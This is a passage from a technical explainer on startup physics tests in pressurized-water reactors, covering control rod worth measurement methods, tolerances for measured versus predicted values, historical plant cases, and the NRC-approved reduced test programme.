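Boron dilution is the traditional method for measuring rod worth. Operators feed unborated water into the coolant at a steady rate, and reactivity rises slowly. Before it rises far, they insert the bank a few steps, and reactivity drops. They repeat this until the bank is fully in, producing a sawtooth trace. On the charts Blake describes, an engineer drew straight lines through the sloping sections by hand and took the vertical gap at each rod movement as the worth of those steps. Adding up the gaps gives the worth of the bank.

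Each movement is small and the reactor stays close to critical, so the assumption of a fixed neutron pattern holds fairly well. Wang and colleagues describe the method as accurate but slow. Measuring a single bank takes about four hours at a commercial plant. The method also produces waste water, because operators have to displace borated water to lower the boron concentration, by about 90 ppm for a 900 pcm bank.

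Edwards compared TU Electric's calculated rod worths with dilution measurements for 23 banks over five reactor cycles. The calculated values were 2.3% lower on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0%. That scatter includes errors from both the code and the measurements, so the measurements' own random error was probably below 4%.

### Exchanging one bank for another

Rod exchange, or rod swap, needs only one dilution. Westinghouse began developing the method in 1978, and *Rod Bank Worth Measurements Utilizing Bank Exchange* (Camden, Palowitch and Tuley, 1982) gives the procedure. Operators choose the bank with the highest predicted worth as the reference and measure it by dilution over its full travel. This gives its total worth, R, and a curve of worth against position. Starting with the reference bank in and all others out, they hold the boron constant and insert a test bank while withdrawing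 the reference bank to keep the reactor critical. When the test bank is fully in, they record the reference bank's position.

The part of the reference bank that came out must balance the test bank that went in. If R is 900 pcm and the part still inserted is worth 200 pcm on the measured curve, the test bank comes to 700 pcm. But the operators measured that curve with the test bank out of the core. A rod lowers the neutron level around it and raises it elsewhere, so the remaining part of the reference bank may be worth more or less than 200 pcm now that another bank is in. Nobody can measure that directly, and Westinghouse gets round the difficulty with a factor from its design code:

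worth of test bank = R − α × ΔR

ΔR is the worth of the part still inserted, according to the measured curve, and α corrects it for the presence of the test bank. If α is 1.2 in the example, the test bank is worth 660 pcm instead of 700.

An error in α affects weak banks most, because the reference bank hardly moves and most of the reference bank's worth stays in the correction term. At Vogtle, the reference bank measured 896 pcm and the weakest bank 207 pcm, which left 689 pcm in the correction term. A 5% error in α would have changed the result by 34 pcm, about a sixth of the weakest bank's worth.

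TU Electric instead leaves α out of the measured value and compares the plain difference, R − ΔR, with a calculation of the same quantity. This keeps the measurement cleaner, but the calculation now needs the reference bank position that the operators recorded. The engineers therefore compute the bank worths in advance but can finish the prediction only after the test. I would not call that circular, since the recorded position only determines where they read the calculated curves.

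Small departures from the ideal procedure also need correcting. The largest, according to Edwards, is usually that the reference bank was not quite fully inserted at the start. The boron concentration may also drift during the test by less than the chemists can detect, so Edwards recommends swapping the banks back afterwards and checking for drift by comparing the reference bank's first and last positions.

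Prairie Island 1 in Minnesota measured the same core by both methods, in its ninth cycle. Edwards's figures show how strongly a bank's worth depends on what else is in the core:

| Bank, in order of insertion for dilution | Dilution, earlier banks left in (pcm) | Exchange (pcm) |
|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 1,356 | 1,356 |
| B | 1,024 | 653 |
| D | 778 | 915 |
| C | 1,817 | 1,009 |

The two columns can both be right, because a bank's worth depends on where the other banks are. Bank B was worth 1,024 pcm with bank A fully in, and 653 pcm with A roughly half withdrawn. A prediction is therefore comparable with a measurement only if it assumes the same rod positions. For this core, the code's predictions were 4 to 5% below the worths measured by dilution, and 6 to 10% below the worths inferred by exchange for the three other banks.

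For 28 banks in four cycles, TU Electric's calculated worths averaged 0.5% above the exchange measurements, with a standard deviation of 6.0%. The wider scatter doesn't prove that exchange is the worse method, because most of the cores were different. In one of them, the second cycle of Catawba 1 in South Carolina, the calculated worth was too high for every bank.

However, an error in the reference bank's measurement carries over to all the others. At Vogtle, all nine banks measured weaker than predicted. Their total worth was 6.2% below prediction, and the reference bank's worth was 4.7% below. Nobody could tell from those figures alone whether the rods were weak or the reference measurement was low.

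Camden and colleagues also compared the two methods on simulated cores. They changed the fuel enrichment and the previous cycle's burnup in a model, then calculated what each method would have measured. Both methods' results differed from the original prediction by very similar amounts. The public version of their report omits the numbers, including those from side-by-side tests at real plants, and they limit the conclusion to Westinghouse's own codes.

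### Driving a bank in at full speed

Dynamic rod worth measurement needs no boron dilution. *Simulation error propagation for a dynamic rod worth measurement technique*, a paper from North Carolina State University, traces the technique to the Krško plant. In the procedure it describes, the core starts slightly supercritical with all rods out. Operators drive one bank in at its maximum speed while recording the detector signals, then withdraw it and move to the next. A closely related Slovenian method takes about 15 minutes per bank.

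*Methodology of the Westinghouse dynamic rod worth measurement technique* (1992) reports that the technique was tried at two startups of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin and that its accuracy was comparable to that of the dilution and exchange methods. Westinghouse says the technique has been used hundreds of times since the NRC approved it in 1996. Korean plants have used Korea's own version to measure 2,600 bank worths since 2006, according to *Investigation of Fixed Neutron Source Effect in Dynamic Control Rod Reactivity Measurement* (Jo, Lee and Lee, 2022).

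The faster method requires more calculation. Inserting a whole bank within minutes changes the distribution of neutrons across the core, and a detector outside the vessel mainly measures neutrons from the nearest assemblies. Stefani and colleagues dropped a control bank into their research reactor and read four detectors around it. The uncorrected results for the same bank were −3,007, −3,214, −3,592 and −4,850 pcm. The reactor was small and the bank very strong, so the effect should be milder in a power reactor, but it is too large to ignore.

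Two calculated factors deal with this. Wang and colleagues, who applied them to rod drops in an experimental reactor, define them as follows:

C(detector) = calculated neutron pattern at the detector now / the same at the start

C(dynamic) = calculated static reactivity / calculated dynamic reactivity

Dividing the detector signal by the first factor gives the neutron level of the whole core, which goes into the reactivity formula. The result is still a dynamic reactivity, because delayed neutrons appearing during the insertion come from fissions that happened when the pattern was different. The design code predicts worth by comparing two settled states, so the measured value must be multiplied by C(dynamic) before engineers can compare it with the prediction.

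Another weakness is that the neutron level drops quickly as a strong bank goes in, so any constant background makes up more of the reading. In a small experimental reactor, the signal can fall below what the detector can measure, so Wang and colleagues dropped single rods instead.

### Two companies, one set of signals

If a design code supplies both the prediction and the correction factors, an error in the code could in principle push the measured value towards the wrong prediction. Duke Power's *Dynamic Rod Worth Measurement Using CASMO/SIMULATE* (1999) is a good test of how much this matters. Duke had bought the dynamic method from Westinghouse in 1997 and wanted to calculate the factors itself. For six startups at its Catawba and McGuire plants, it processed the measurements with factors from its own codes and compared the results with Westinghouse's.

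Each startup involved nine banks, so there were 54 pairs of measured worths and 54 pairs of predictions. The measured worths differed by 3.6 pcm on average and never by more than 10.6. The predictions differed by 13 pcm on average and by up to 39. The widest disagreements were at McGuire 2, cycle 13:

| Bank | Measured, Westinghouse factors (pcm) | Measured, Duke factors (pcm) | Predicted by Westinghouse (pcm) | Predicted by Duke (pcm) |
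|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown A | 277.6 | 278.1 | 295.7 | 256.5 |
| Control D | 598.9 | 594.6 | 609.2 | 570.3 |
| Control C | 815.0 | 816.3 | 780.9 | 814.2 |
| All nine banks | 5,155.0 | 5,122.0 | 5,010.4 | 4,954.0 |

For shutdown bank A, Duke's prediction was 39 pcm below Westinghouse's, but its measured value was half a pcm higher. Both measured values fell between the two predictions. The predicted and measured totals also differed by unrelated amounts. Duke's predicted total was furthest below Westinghouse's at Catawba 1, cycle 12, by 1.9%, but the measured totals there differed by only 0.3%. At McGuire 1, cycle 13, the predicted totals differed by 0.1% and the measured totals by 0.7%. If the factors had been pulling the measurements towards the predictions, the measured totals would have differed most where the predicted totals did.

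One reason is that both factors are ratios, so an error that raises the calculated neutron level by the same proportion at the start and at the end cancels out. Errors in a predicted rod worth do not cancel in this way.

Shutdown bank B at Catawba 2, cycle 10, is further evidence that measurement adds information beyond the predictions. The two companies used separately developed codes and predicted worths of 916 and 914 pcm, while the measured values were 1,005 and 1,001 pcm. Both predictions were about 88 pcm below the measurement, a gap that comparing the two codes would not have revealed.

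But the two sets of factors were not fully independent. Both companies derived them with Westinghouse's method, using the same loading patterns and plant data. Duke also chose a published set of delayed-neutron data to improve the comparison of bank worths, which was reasonable engineering but accounts for some of the agreement. A mistake in the shared method, or in delayed-neutron data that both companies accepted, would have shifted both measurements together. The 88 pcm gap at Catawba could come from such a mistake, though an error in both predictions is at least as plausible. The trials at Point Beach test the method more directly, because dilution doesn't use the two factors, although it still depends on the delayed-neutron data.

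The study also did not cover a core that differed from its design. The factors apply to the intended loading pattern, so if a crew had put assemblies in the wrong places, both companies would have corrected the signals for the wrong core. The measured worths would probably still have disagreed with the predictions, but the size of the disagreement would no longer have been straightforward to interpret.

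Measurements made with the dynamic method depend partly on the accepted methods that ISO assumes for both design and prediction. For Duke's cores, changing the code changed a measured bank worth by about 10 pcm at most, while measured and predicted worths differed by up to 88 pcm. The tests could therefore still detect an error specific to one code, but they are much less able to detect an error that every code shares.

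## How close must measurement and prediction be, and what happens when they are not?

Measured and predicted values rarely agree exactly, so plant staff have to decide before the tests how large a gap they will accept and what they will do about a larger one. A single limit isn't enough, because a gap can be large enough to suggest a mistake while the core is still well within its safety limits. A core designed to run close to a safety limit can also breach it even if the prediction was nearly right.

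### Review criteria and acceptance criteria

ISO distinguishes review criteria from acceptance criteria. A review criterion sets a tolerance for the difference between measurement and prediction, and exceeding it suggests a problem with the core, the measurement or the prediction. An acceptance criterion comes from an assumption in the safety analysis or from the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to its licence.

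Surry 1 in Virginia used both a review tolerance and an acceptance criterion in November 2019, at the start of its thirtieth cycle. According to Dominion Energy's *Surry Unit 1 Cycle 30 Startup Physics Tests Report* (2020), the predicted critical boron concentration was 1,589 ppm and the measured concentration was 1,588 ppm. The review tolerance was ±39 ppm, and the acceptance criterion allowed a difference of 1,000 pcm, or about 130 ppm in that core.

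The limits on the temperature coefficient show how a licence limit becomes an acceptance criterion. Surry's licence capped the moderator coefficient at +6.0 pcm/°F. To turn this into a limit on the isothermal coefficient, the engineers subtracted 0.5 for measurement error and added the calculated fuel coefficient of −1.65:

highest acceptable isothermal coefficient = 6.0 − 0.5 − 1.65 = +3.85 pcm/°F

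The review criterion was the predicted value of −2.27 pcm/°F, plus or minus 2. The operators measured −1.77, which met both the review criterion and the acceptance limit. A measurement of +1.0 would still have been well within the acceptance limit, but it would have differed from the prediction by 3.3 pcm/°F, and the engineers would have had to find out why. A core with a predicted coefficient of +3.5 and a measured one of +4.0 would meet the review criterion but exceed the acceptance limit.

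Some limits apply in only one direction. *Acceptance and Review Criteria for Reactor Tests*, a table for the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin that the NRC's document library dates to August 1982, sets two limits on the total worth of the measured rods. The review criterion required the total to be within 10% of the prediction, while the acceptance criterion required only that it be no more than 10% below the prediction. Rods that are stronger than predicted make a reactor easier to shut down, but they still mean that the calculation or the measurement is wrong.

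ISO's standard uses only review criteria and leaves acceptance criteria to each plant's safety analysis and licence. The two-level approach is much older than the standard. The NRC's *Acceptance for Referencing of Topical Report VEP-FRD-36* (1980) approved the rod-exchange method of the utility that ran Surry, and the utility's report included two levels of criteria for judging the results.

According to ISO, meeting or failing a test criterion does not settle whether the core is deficient, because nobody can know in advance what will go wrong during testing or how far conditions will depart from those assumed in the prediction. ISO therefore tells plants to apply the criteria with common sense and to consider earlier cycles and similar reactors. This is reasonable, but a team under pressure to restart the reactor could use that discretion to explain away an awkward result. Setting the criterion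 beforehand doesn't prevent this, but it does mean there is a record that the result missed the criterion.

### Tolerances that plants have used

These limits come from four startup programmes at three American plants:

| Plant and date | Kind of limit | Boron, all rods out | One rod group | All measured groups | Isothermal temperature coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs 1, December 1980 | Not specified | ±100 ppm | – | – | ±3 pcm/°F |
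| Kewaunee, August 1982 | Review | ±50 ppm | ±15% | ±10% | ±3 pcm/°F |
| Kewaunee, August 1982 | Acceptance | ±100 ppm | – | No more than 10% below prediction | Negative in the operating range |
| Calvert Cliffs 1, July 1988 | Review | ±50 ppm | ±100 to ±114 pcm | ±10% | ±3 pcm/°F at full power |
| Surry 1, November 2019 | Review | ±39 ppm | ±15%, or ±100 pcm for groups of 600 pcm or less | ±10% | ±2 pcm/°F |
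| Surry 1, November 2019 | Acceptance | 1,000 pcm (about 130 ppm) | None | None | No higher than +3.85 pcm/°F |

The 1988 figures are from Baltimore Gas and Electric's *Summary of Startup Testing for Calvert Cliffs Unit One Cycle Ten* (1988). Calvert Cliffs halved its boron tolerance in under eight years, and Surry's is even tighter. The rod tolerances hardly changed in almost four decades. Three plants are too few to establish an industry trend.

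The 15% tolerance for one rod group is about as tight as the methods can support. TU Electric's calculated worths differed from its rod-exchange measurements with a standard deviation of 6.0%, so 15% is two and a half standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one healthy group in 80 would fall outside the tolerance. The fixed allowance of 100 pcm for weak groups is looser in relative terms. Surry's weakest group had a predicted worth of 299 pcm, so it could have been a third weaker than predicted and still passed. The looser allowance suits rod exchange, which is least accurate for weak groups.

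Better instruments can justify a narrower tolerance. ANS (2013) answered a correspondent who suspected that a new criterion for the flux symmetry test had little to do with safety. The original criterion allowed an absolute difference of 0.1 in relative power as an alternative to a percentage, because measurements near the edge of the core were poor at low power. An assembly there may produce only 0.3 times the average power, so a difference of about a third was acceptable under the original criterion. Measurement systems have since improved, and the working group agreed that a difference above 10% between symmetric positions is unusual even at the edge and may mean that something is wrong.

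The limit of 1,000 pcm, usually written as 1% Δk/k, also appears in the technical specifications of other American plants. It is equivalent to roughly 100 to 150 ppm of boron, depending on how much reactivity each ppm removes. *Core Reactivity*, part of the explanatory text for the McGuire plant's specifications, says that the limit is based on engineering judgement. A deviation of 1% is larger than anyone expects in normal operation, so the plant has to evaluate it. Although the limit has the legal force of an acceptance criterion, it did not come from an accident calculation. In practice, it works like a very wide review criterion with a deadline for the evaluation.

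The ISO standard requires review criteria to allow for uncertainty in both the measurement and the prediction. The user's guide to its 2018 edition offers typical values but advises plants to develop their own from the differences they expect between the two. A tolerance copied from another plant may be too wide for a well-tested code or too narrow for a core with unusual fuel.

### What a tolerance can detect

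Suppose the error in a plant's boron prediction has a standard deviation of 20 ppm and the error in its measurement has one of 10 ppm. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel on some occasions and add up on others, so their squares add:

combined standard deviation = √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22 ppm

Assume also that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the engineers have already subtracted any known bias. With a limit of 50 ppm, a healthy core then fails the test about 2.5% of the time. If a fault shifts the true boron concentration by 80 ppm, the test detects it about 91% of the time. In the other 9%, random errors happen to offset enough of the fault to bring the gap back under 50 ppm. The same calculation for three of the limits above gives:

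| Limit | Healthy cores that fail | 50 ppm fault detected | 80 ppm fault detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 ppm | 8% | 69% | 97% |
| 50 ppm | 2.5% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 ppm | Less than 0.001% | 1% | 19% |

A limit of 100 ppm almost never causes a false alarm, but with these errors it would miss four out of five faults of 80 ppm. It works as a boundary that the core must not cross but is a poor way to look for mistakes. A fault exactly as large as the limit is detected only half the time, whatever the limit is.

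Tightening the limit detects more faults but causes more false alarms. Reducing the errors improves both, mainly when the plant reduces the larger error. Halving the measurement error to 5 ppm lowers the combined error only from 22 to 21 ppm. Halving the prediction error to 10 ppm lowers it to 14 ppm, and a 50 ppm limit would then detect 98% of 80 ppm faults and fail only about one healthy core in 2,500. With errors like these, a better design code would therefore help more than better chemistry measurements.

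False alarms also add up over a test programme. Surry's report compares 11 zero-power results with predictions. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of failing in a healthy core, about one startup in four would have at least one failure. The real rate should be lower, because several of the results depend on the same measurement and tend to fail together. Even so, a plant that treated every failure as proof of a bad core would often stop when the core was healthy.

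Plants can soften the trade-off by setting several limits with different consequences. At Surry, a tighter set of criteria determined when the operators had to make their first map of the power distribution. They could wait until 50% power if all the zero-power results met these criteria, but only until 30% if any did not. A moderately poor result therefore led to an earlier check instead of a halt. In 2019 every result met the tighter criteria, but the operators still made the map at 28.5% because they expected to have to pause there for water chemistry.

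### Two passes at Calvert Cliffs

Separate tolerances can also hide a discrepancy between two results that both pass. Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland became critical for its fifth cycle on 21 December 1980. The predictions were in a document dated six days earlier. The operators measured the critical boron concentration with all the rods out and again with five groups of rods inserted:

| Condition | Measured | Predicted | Difference |
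|---|---|---|---|
| All rods out | 1,300 ppm | 1,302 ± 100 ppm | −2 ppm |
| Five groups inserted | 1,008 ppm | 1,028 ± 100 ppm | −20 ppm |
| Effect of the rods (by subtraction) | 292 ppm | 274 ppm | +18 ppm |

Both measurements passed easily, but the rods replaced 292 ppm of boron instead of the predicted 274, so their apparent effect was about 7% larger than calculated. The plant had set no tolerance on this difference, and its tolerances on the two measurements would have allowed a much larger one. If the measurements had been 1,202 and 1,128 ppm, both would still have passed, but the rods would have replaced only 74 ppm of boron, about a quarter of the predicted amount.

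The NRC's inspection report (1981) cites the rods-in result under the heading of shutdown margin and describes it as well within the predicted range. That result is weak evidence about shutdown by itself because it depends on the fuel's reactivity as well as the rods' strength, so fuel that was less reactive than predicted could have hidden weak rods. The inspector also reviewed the plant's direct measurements of rod worth, which are much better evidence.

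The 7% excess also does not show that the rods were 7% stronger than predicted. If each boron measurement is uncertain by about 10 ppm, as Edwards states, the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 14 ppm, so measurement error could explain a gap of 18 ppm. Each ppm of boron may also have absorbed slightly fewer neutrons than the code calculated, so that more boron was needed to match the same rods. A shortfall of 20 ppm with rods inserted was not unusual for the site. *Summary of Startup Testing*, on the second cycle of the site's other reactor, records a first criticality 27 ppm below prediction with one rod group partly inserted.

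In the same reactor's tenth cycle, in July 1988, the measured boron concentrations were 1,750 ppm with the rods out and 1,403 ppm with the five groups in, against predictions of 1,780 and 1,411. The difference between the two concentrations made the rods appear 6% weaker than predicted. But when the operators measured the worth of each group directly, the total was 3,005 pcm against a predicted 3,056, only 1.7% lower. Subtracting boron concentrations is a useful cross-check because it takes no extra work, but it cannot separate an error in the rods from an error in the boron.

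The 1.7% shortfall was the net result of larger errors that partly cancelled, as errors had at Almaraz. One group was 10% weaker than predicted and another 6% stronger, each within its own tolerance.

Surry's engineers now adjust the boron prediction for the reference bank inserted by whatever error they found with all the rods out, before comparing it with the measurement. This removes any error in the fuel's overall reactivity, so the second test concerns only the inserted bank and the boron that replaces it. In 2019 the adjustment moved the prediction from 1,408 to 1,407 ppm, and the measured value was 1,410 ppm. The tolerance is also tighter, at ±28 ppm. The actual Calvert Cliffs results from 1980 would have passed this test with a difference of 18 ppm, but the hypothetical pair of 1,202 and 1,128 ppm would have failed with a difference of 200 ppm.

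At Calvert Cliffs, the predicted temperature coefficient was +2.57 pcm/°F and the measured value, after a small correction for rod position, was +2.41. The tolerance was ±3 pcm/°F, so even a slightly negative coefficient would have passed. The small gap between the two values is therefore much stronger evidence that the prediction was good than the pass alone.

### After a miss

When a result misses its review criterion, engineers should usually first suspect the measurement or a chance combination of errors. If one core in 200 had an 80 ppm fault and the 50 ppm limit were applied to 1,000 startups, the test would detect four or five of the five faulty cores, but about 25 healthy ones would also fail. Only about one miss in six or seven would come from a real fault.

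Under ISO's procedure, the plant first checks that nothing went wrong in the measurement and that the test conditions matched those in the prediction. For a boron result, this means checking the samples, the rod positions and the coolant temperature. The plant then tries to confirm the result by reanalysing the data, repeating the measurement or using another method. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment reduces random error but not systematic error, so using a different method is more informative. At Kewaunee, if rod exchange gave unacceptable results, the operators had to use boron dilution to measure all the remaining control banks and one of the two shutdown banks.

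The plant also informs the organisation that designed the core. The designers can tell which parts of the safety analysis depend on the value that missed, and whether the discrepancy has consequences that the test team would not see. After a miss, the plant should also run tests that ISO normally leaves out as redundant.

ISO advises engineers to read all the results together, because most real problems affect more than one of them. An error in a boron sample will make the boron result wrong, while the rod worths and the temperature coefficient look normal. If the fuel is less reactive than designed, the boron concentration will be low, and the temperature coefficient should be more negative than predicted because the water contains less boron. Incorrect delayed-neutron data would shift all the rod worths but leave the boron endpoint almost unchanged.

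Surry's 2019 results show the limits of this kind of interpretation. All six rod banks measured weaker than predicted, by 3% to 6%, and their total was 3.5% low. The reference bank was also 3.5% low, so an error in the reference measurement could explain most of the pattern, as at Vogtle, but so could slightly wrong delayed-neutron data or rods that really were weaker. The boron cross-check does not distinguish between these explanations. It put the reference bank's effect at 178 ppm against a predicted 181 ppm, and an error of a few ppm would be enough to change the conclusion. Every result was well within its tolerance, so nobody had to determine the cause.

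If a plant cannot explain a difference, ISO's 2018 edition calls for an evaluation of its effect on safety and, if necessary, restrictions on operation. The 2022 edition requires the plant to resolve any failed review or acceptance criterion before moving to the next power level. It also recommends working out in advance how to resolve each kind of failure. Kewaunee had such a scheme decades earlier. If a low-power result missed only a review criterion, a plant committee had to see the engineers' re-evaluation before the reactor reached full power. If the result missed an acceptance criterion, the committee had to consider it before power passed 5%.

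In July 1988, during testing at 60% power at Calvert Cliffs 1, the measured relative power of the central assembly differed from the prediction by more than the 10% review criterion. The engineers concluded that the operators had raised power more slowly than the prediction assumed. Power history affects how xenon builds up across the core, which changes the power distribution. The engineers repeated the calculation with the actual power history, and all further comparisons met the criteria.

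The engineers made this correction after they knew the result, as Engel and Prince had done at Oak Ridge, but it was easy to defend because the input they changed had definitely been wrong and the plant had recorded the power history independently of the disputed result. The later comparisons at higher power tested the corrected calculation further.

The revision to the prediction for the HTTR, a gas-cooled test reactor in Japan, was less clear-cut. According to NRIC's *Startup Physics Assessment* (2024), engineers re-evaluated the nitrogen in the graphite, the boron impurities in dummy blocks, the nuclear data library and the treatment of the coated fuel particles. Their updated prediction was that the reactor would need 18 ± 1 columns of fuel to become critical. Each change may have been justified, but because all four were made together, a match between the predicted and measured number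 of columns cannot confirm any one of them.

Licence limits also set deadlines. If the measured reactivity at McGuire differs from the prediction by more than 1%, the plant has 72 hours to evaluate the core design and the safety analysis. *Core Reactivity* justifies the delay by the low probability of a serious accident in that time. If the boron sample was taken under conditions that did not match the calculation, engineers can recalculate the expected concentration. If something in the core has physically changed, they must evaluate the change and correct it if possible. If the calculation method is at fault, they must revise it. If they conclude that the core is acceptable, the reactor may continue to operate, with extra restrictions if necessary. Otherwise, the operators must shut it down within six hours.

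Within the equivalent of 60 days at full power after refuelling, McGuire's engineers shift the predicted boron curve to match the measured concentration, provided the two already agree reasonably well. This removes any initial error, such as a prediction that was 40 ppm too high, from later comparisons, which then show whether the core is changing as expected. The early measurements are therefore the main opportunity to test the absolute prediction for that cycle, and engineers need to keep the original figures to learn the code's bias.

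The 2018 edition of ISO's standard requires a plant to document its test methods, the measured and predicted values with any corrections, the criteria it set beforehand, and its evaluation of the results. In 1980, an NRC inspector found problems with this kind of documentation at Calvert Cliffs. An engineer had calculated the critical boron concentration from personal notes instead of following the procedure, and the summary report gave one rod position as 105 inches when the test records showed 102. The plant promised detailed procedures for its next startup.

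## Which faults have the tests caught, and when can they be skipped?

In 2001 a group of utilities with reactors designed by Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer, told the NRC that it wanted to stop measuring rod worth and the temperature coefficient at zero power after most refuellings. To make its case, the group had to find out which faults those tests had caught and which had been caught by other checks.

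### The search for past faults

Westinghouse's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station STAR Program Implementation Report* (2013) describes how engineers compiled the record. They searched the NRC's document library and the event database of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American utilities share operating experience. The keyword search returned many thousands of documents, which the engineers screened by title and abstract. They read the likely ones and rejected most of those. Westinghouse later repeated the search for events since about 2002 to support an application from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

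The engineers sorted the problems by cause. A design prediction problem is an inaccuracy in the design code. An as-built problem is a core that differs from its design, or a mistake in using the code. A test performance problem is an error introduced by the testing. The wrong composition that Meunier entered for the Turkey Point assembly would count as an as-built problem, because the code was sound but its input was wrong.

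The search left out the internal records in which Westinghouse and the plants log problems and their corrections. Westinghouse expected most of the entries there to be too small to matter, already fixed before the startup tests began, or unrelated to the tests under review. That is plausible, but engineers would also use those records to log a missed review criterion that they explained within a day or two. The search is therefore a better guide to serious faults than to everything useful the tests have found.

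### What caught each fault

The NRC reviewed the original search when it evaluated the utilities' proposal, and Westinghouse quotes its findings fault by fault. Leaving aside temperature coefficients outside their limits, they add up to 63 cases:

| Fault | Cases | Inspections and quality checks | Moving, dropping or locating rods | Symmetry test at zero power | Symmetry test or power map at power |
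|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel made incorrectly | 14 | 11 | – | – | 3 |
| Fuel loaded in the wrong place | 5 | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| Fuel bent or damaged | 8 | 1 | 7 | – | – |
| Deposits on the fuel | 5 | – | – | – | 5 |
| Control rod disconnected from its drive | 8 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Control rod bent or swollen | 12 | 10 | 2 | – | – |
| Absorber lost from a control rod | 4 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Part of a control rod broken off | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
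| Other | 3 | 2 | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 29 | 14 | 4 | 16 |

Inspections and quality checks caught nearly half the faults. Of the 14 fuel fabrication errors, for example, the manufacturers found eight before shipping the fuel and the plants found three when it arrived. Measurements at power caught another 16 faults. Measurements of rod group worth, boron concentration and the temperature coefficient caught none of the 63 faults.

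Zero-power tests come before power maps, so at the plants where a measurement at power revealed a misloaded assembly, the operators had probably already measured the rod worths and seen nothing wrong. Rod worths can miss this fault because a misplaced assembly mainly changes the power around it, while a rod group's total worth averages over rods in several parts of the core. Some of the groups that a plant measures may have no rods near the fault.

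Disconnected rods are an important exception. In these reactors, a control rod is a cluster of absorber-filled fingers attached to a drive shaft. If workers fail to connect the cluster properly, it stays in the fuel when the drive withdraws, and power falls sharply around it. Symmetry tests at zero power caught four of the eight cases. Detectors inside the core have little signal at that stage, so plants usually compared the worths of individual rods at matching positions. If the plants used that method in these four cases, they found the fault by measuring rod worth, but not through the group measurement that the utilities wanted to drop.

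The temperature coefficient test also found more problems than the table suggests. The original search found 30 cases in which the moderator coefficient was outside its limit, and the NRC noted that the values were measured at zero power. In every case the plant took corrective action and did not violate its technical specifications. For instance, operators can make the coefficient less positive by keeping some rods partly inserted so that the core needs less boron.

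The NRC found no errors in the calculated coefficients, so these cores were apparently close to their limits by design, and an accurate prediction would have given the same warning. Westinghouse found only one more case after about 2002 and attributes this to better predictions, plant procedures and fuel management.

### The wrong boron at Oconee

A more recent fault, in burnable poison rods, also escaped the manufacturer's checks. The boron in these rods holds down the power of fresh fuel early in the cycle. In 2024, startup testing at Oconee 3 in South Carolina gave unexpectedly high peaking factors, which express how far the power at the hottest places exceeds the average. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 21, 2024* (2024), the manufacturer, Framatome, had accidentally mixed pellets containing 0.2% boron with the intended 2.0% pellets. The mixture then went back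 into stock labelled as 2.0%, so checking the rods against the label would not have revealed the error.

The high readings came from position H-5. Framatome's *Burnable Poison Rod Assembly Misload* explains that H-5 contained a fresh fuel assembly, a fresh set of poison rods and a new detector. Any of the three could have caused the high readings, and it would have been easy to blame the detector. The investigation found the wrong pellets in the poison rods at H-5 and in a second set at D-7. Framatome replaced both sets.

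Like a misloaded assembly, this fault mainly affected the power nearby, so the boron concentration and the rod worths could easily have stayed within their tolerances. A plant that had skipped the zero-power rod worth and temperature coefficient tests would still have made the map and seen the high readings. The case therefore supports startup testing in general, but it is weak evidence for keeping the two tests that the utilities wanted to drop.

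### What the reduced programme removes and adds

The NRC approved the utilities' proposal, the Startup Test Activity Reduction (STAR) program, on 14 January 2005. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) summarises the terms. A plant may omit the zero-power measurements of rod worth and the temperature coefficient if the core meets applicability requirements covering core design, fabrication, refuelling, startup testing and control rod lifetime. The core must be "well characterized by an existing database". The approval covered only the plants that had taken part in the project, so others had to make their own case, as Palo Verde did.

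No test in the reduced programme measures the total strength of the control rods. Instead, the plant checks separately the things that could make the rods weaker than predicted:

| What could make the rods weaker | What the plant still checks |
|---|---|
| The design code is inaccurate for this core | The code's record on similar cores |
| A rod contains the wrong absorber or has lost some | Fabrication checks, inspections and limits on rod lifetime |
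| A rod is disconnected | How the rod falls, or how the neutron signal changes when it moves; later, flux symmetry |
| A rod is bent and sticks | Drop times |
| Nearby fuel is wrong or in the wrong place | Loading checks, flux symmetry and power maps |

The utilities added the check on how the rods fall because the old rod worth test had also given some assurance that each rod was connected. Palo Verde received a different arrangement because its rods normally stay attached to their drive shafts during refuelling, inside a structure that workers lift off the fuel. Workers can see whether all the rods have come up with the structure, and they have no chance to put rods back in the wrong places. But rods inside the structure are harder to inspect.

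The detailed requirements are proprietary, but Westinghouse discloses some of the limits on their use. Palo Verde's older control rods had tips of boron carbide wrapped in a steel mesh, and these were more likely to crack and lose absorber than the newer silver-indium-cadmium tips. Westinghouse evaluated only cores in which every full-strength rod had the newer tips, so a core with the older rods would need further evaluation before the plant could skip the tests.

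A calculation replaces the zero-power temperature coefficient measurement. Arizona Public Service's *Application for Technical Specification Change Regarding Moderator Temperature Coefficient (MTC) Surveillance* (2013), which requests use of the programme at Palo Verde, describes the steps. The operators measure the critical boron concentration, and the engineers adjust the predicted coefficient for the measured value. They then check that the adjusted coefficient is within the limit, which at Palo Verde is +5 pcm/°F at zero power or a lower value set for the cycle.

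Suppose the predicted coefficient is +3.0 pcm/°F, the measured boron concentration is 30 ppm higher than predicted, and each extra 100 ppm makes the coefficient 1 pcm/°F more positive. The adjusted coefficient is then +3.3 pcm/°F. Only the 0.3 pcm/°F adjustment comes from a measurement, so nearly all of the assurance depends on the design code.

This departed from the NRC staff's earlier position. The staff had told the utilities that plants had to use measured values, not calculated ones, to satisfy their technical specifications (Holland, 2002, *Summary of Meeting Held on November 28, 2001*). The eventual arrangement allows plants to use the adjusted prediction at startup but requires a measurement at power once the core has run for the equivalent of about 40 days at full power.

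A plant can skip the tests only if the core meets the applicability requirements. Arizona Public Service committed to checking these requirements in its startup procedures and to not using the reduced programme for any cycle that failed them. One requirement is that the measured boron concentration meets its test criteria, so a poor boron result can mean that the plant has to make measurements it had planned to omit. The utility also promised the NRC a report on the first use of the reduced programme, comparing each difference between measurement and calculation with the code's known uncertainty.

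### How it worked at Waterford

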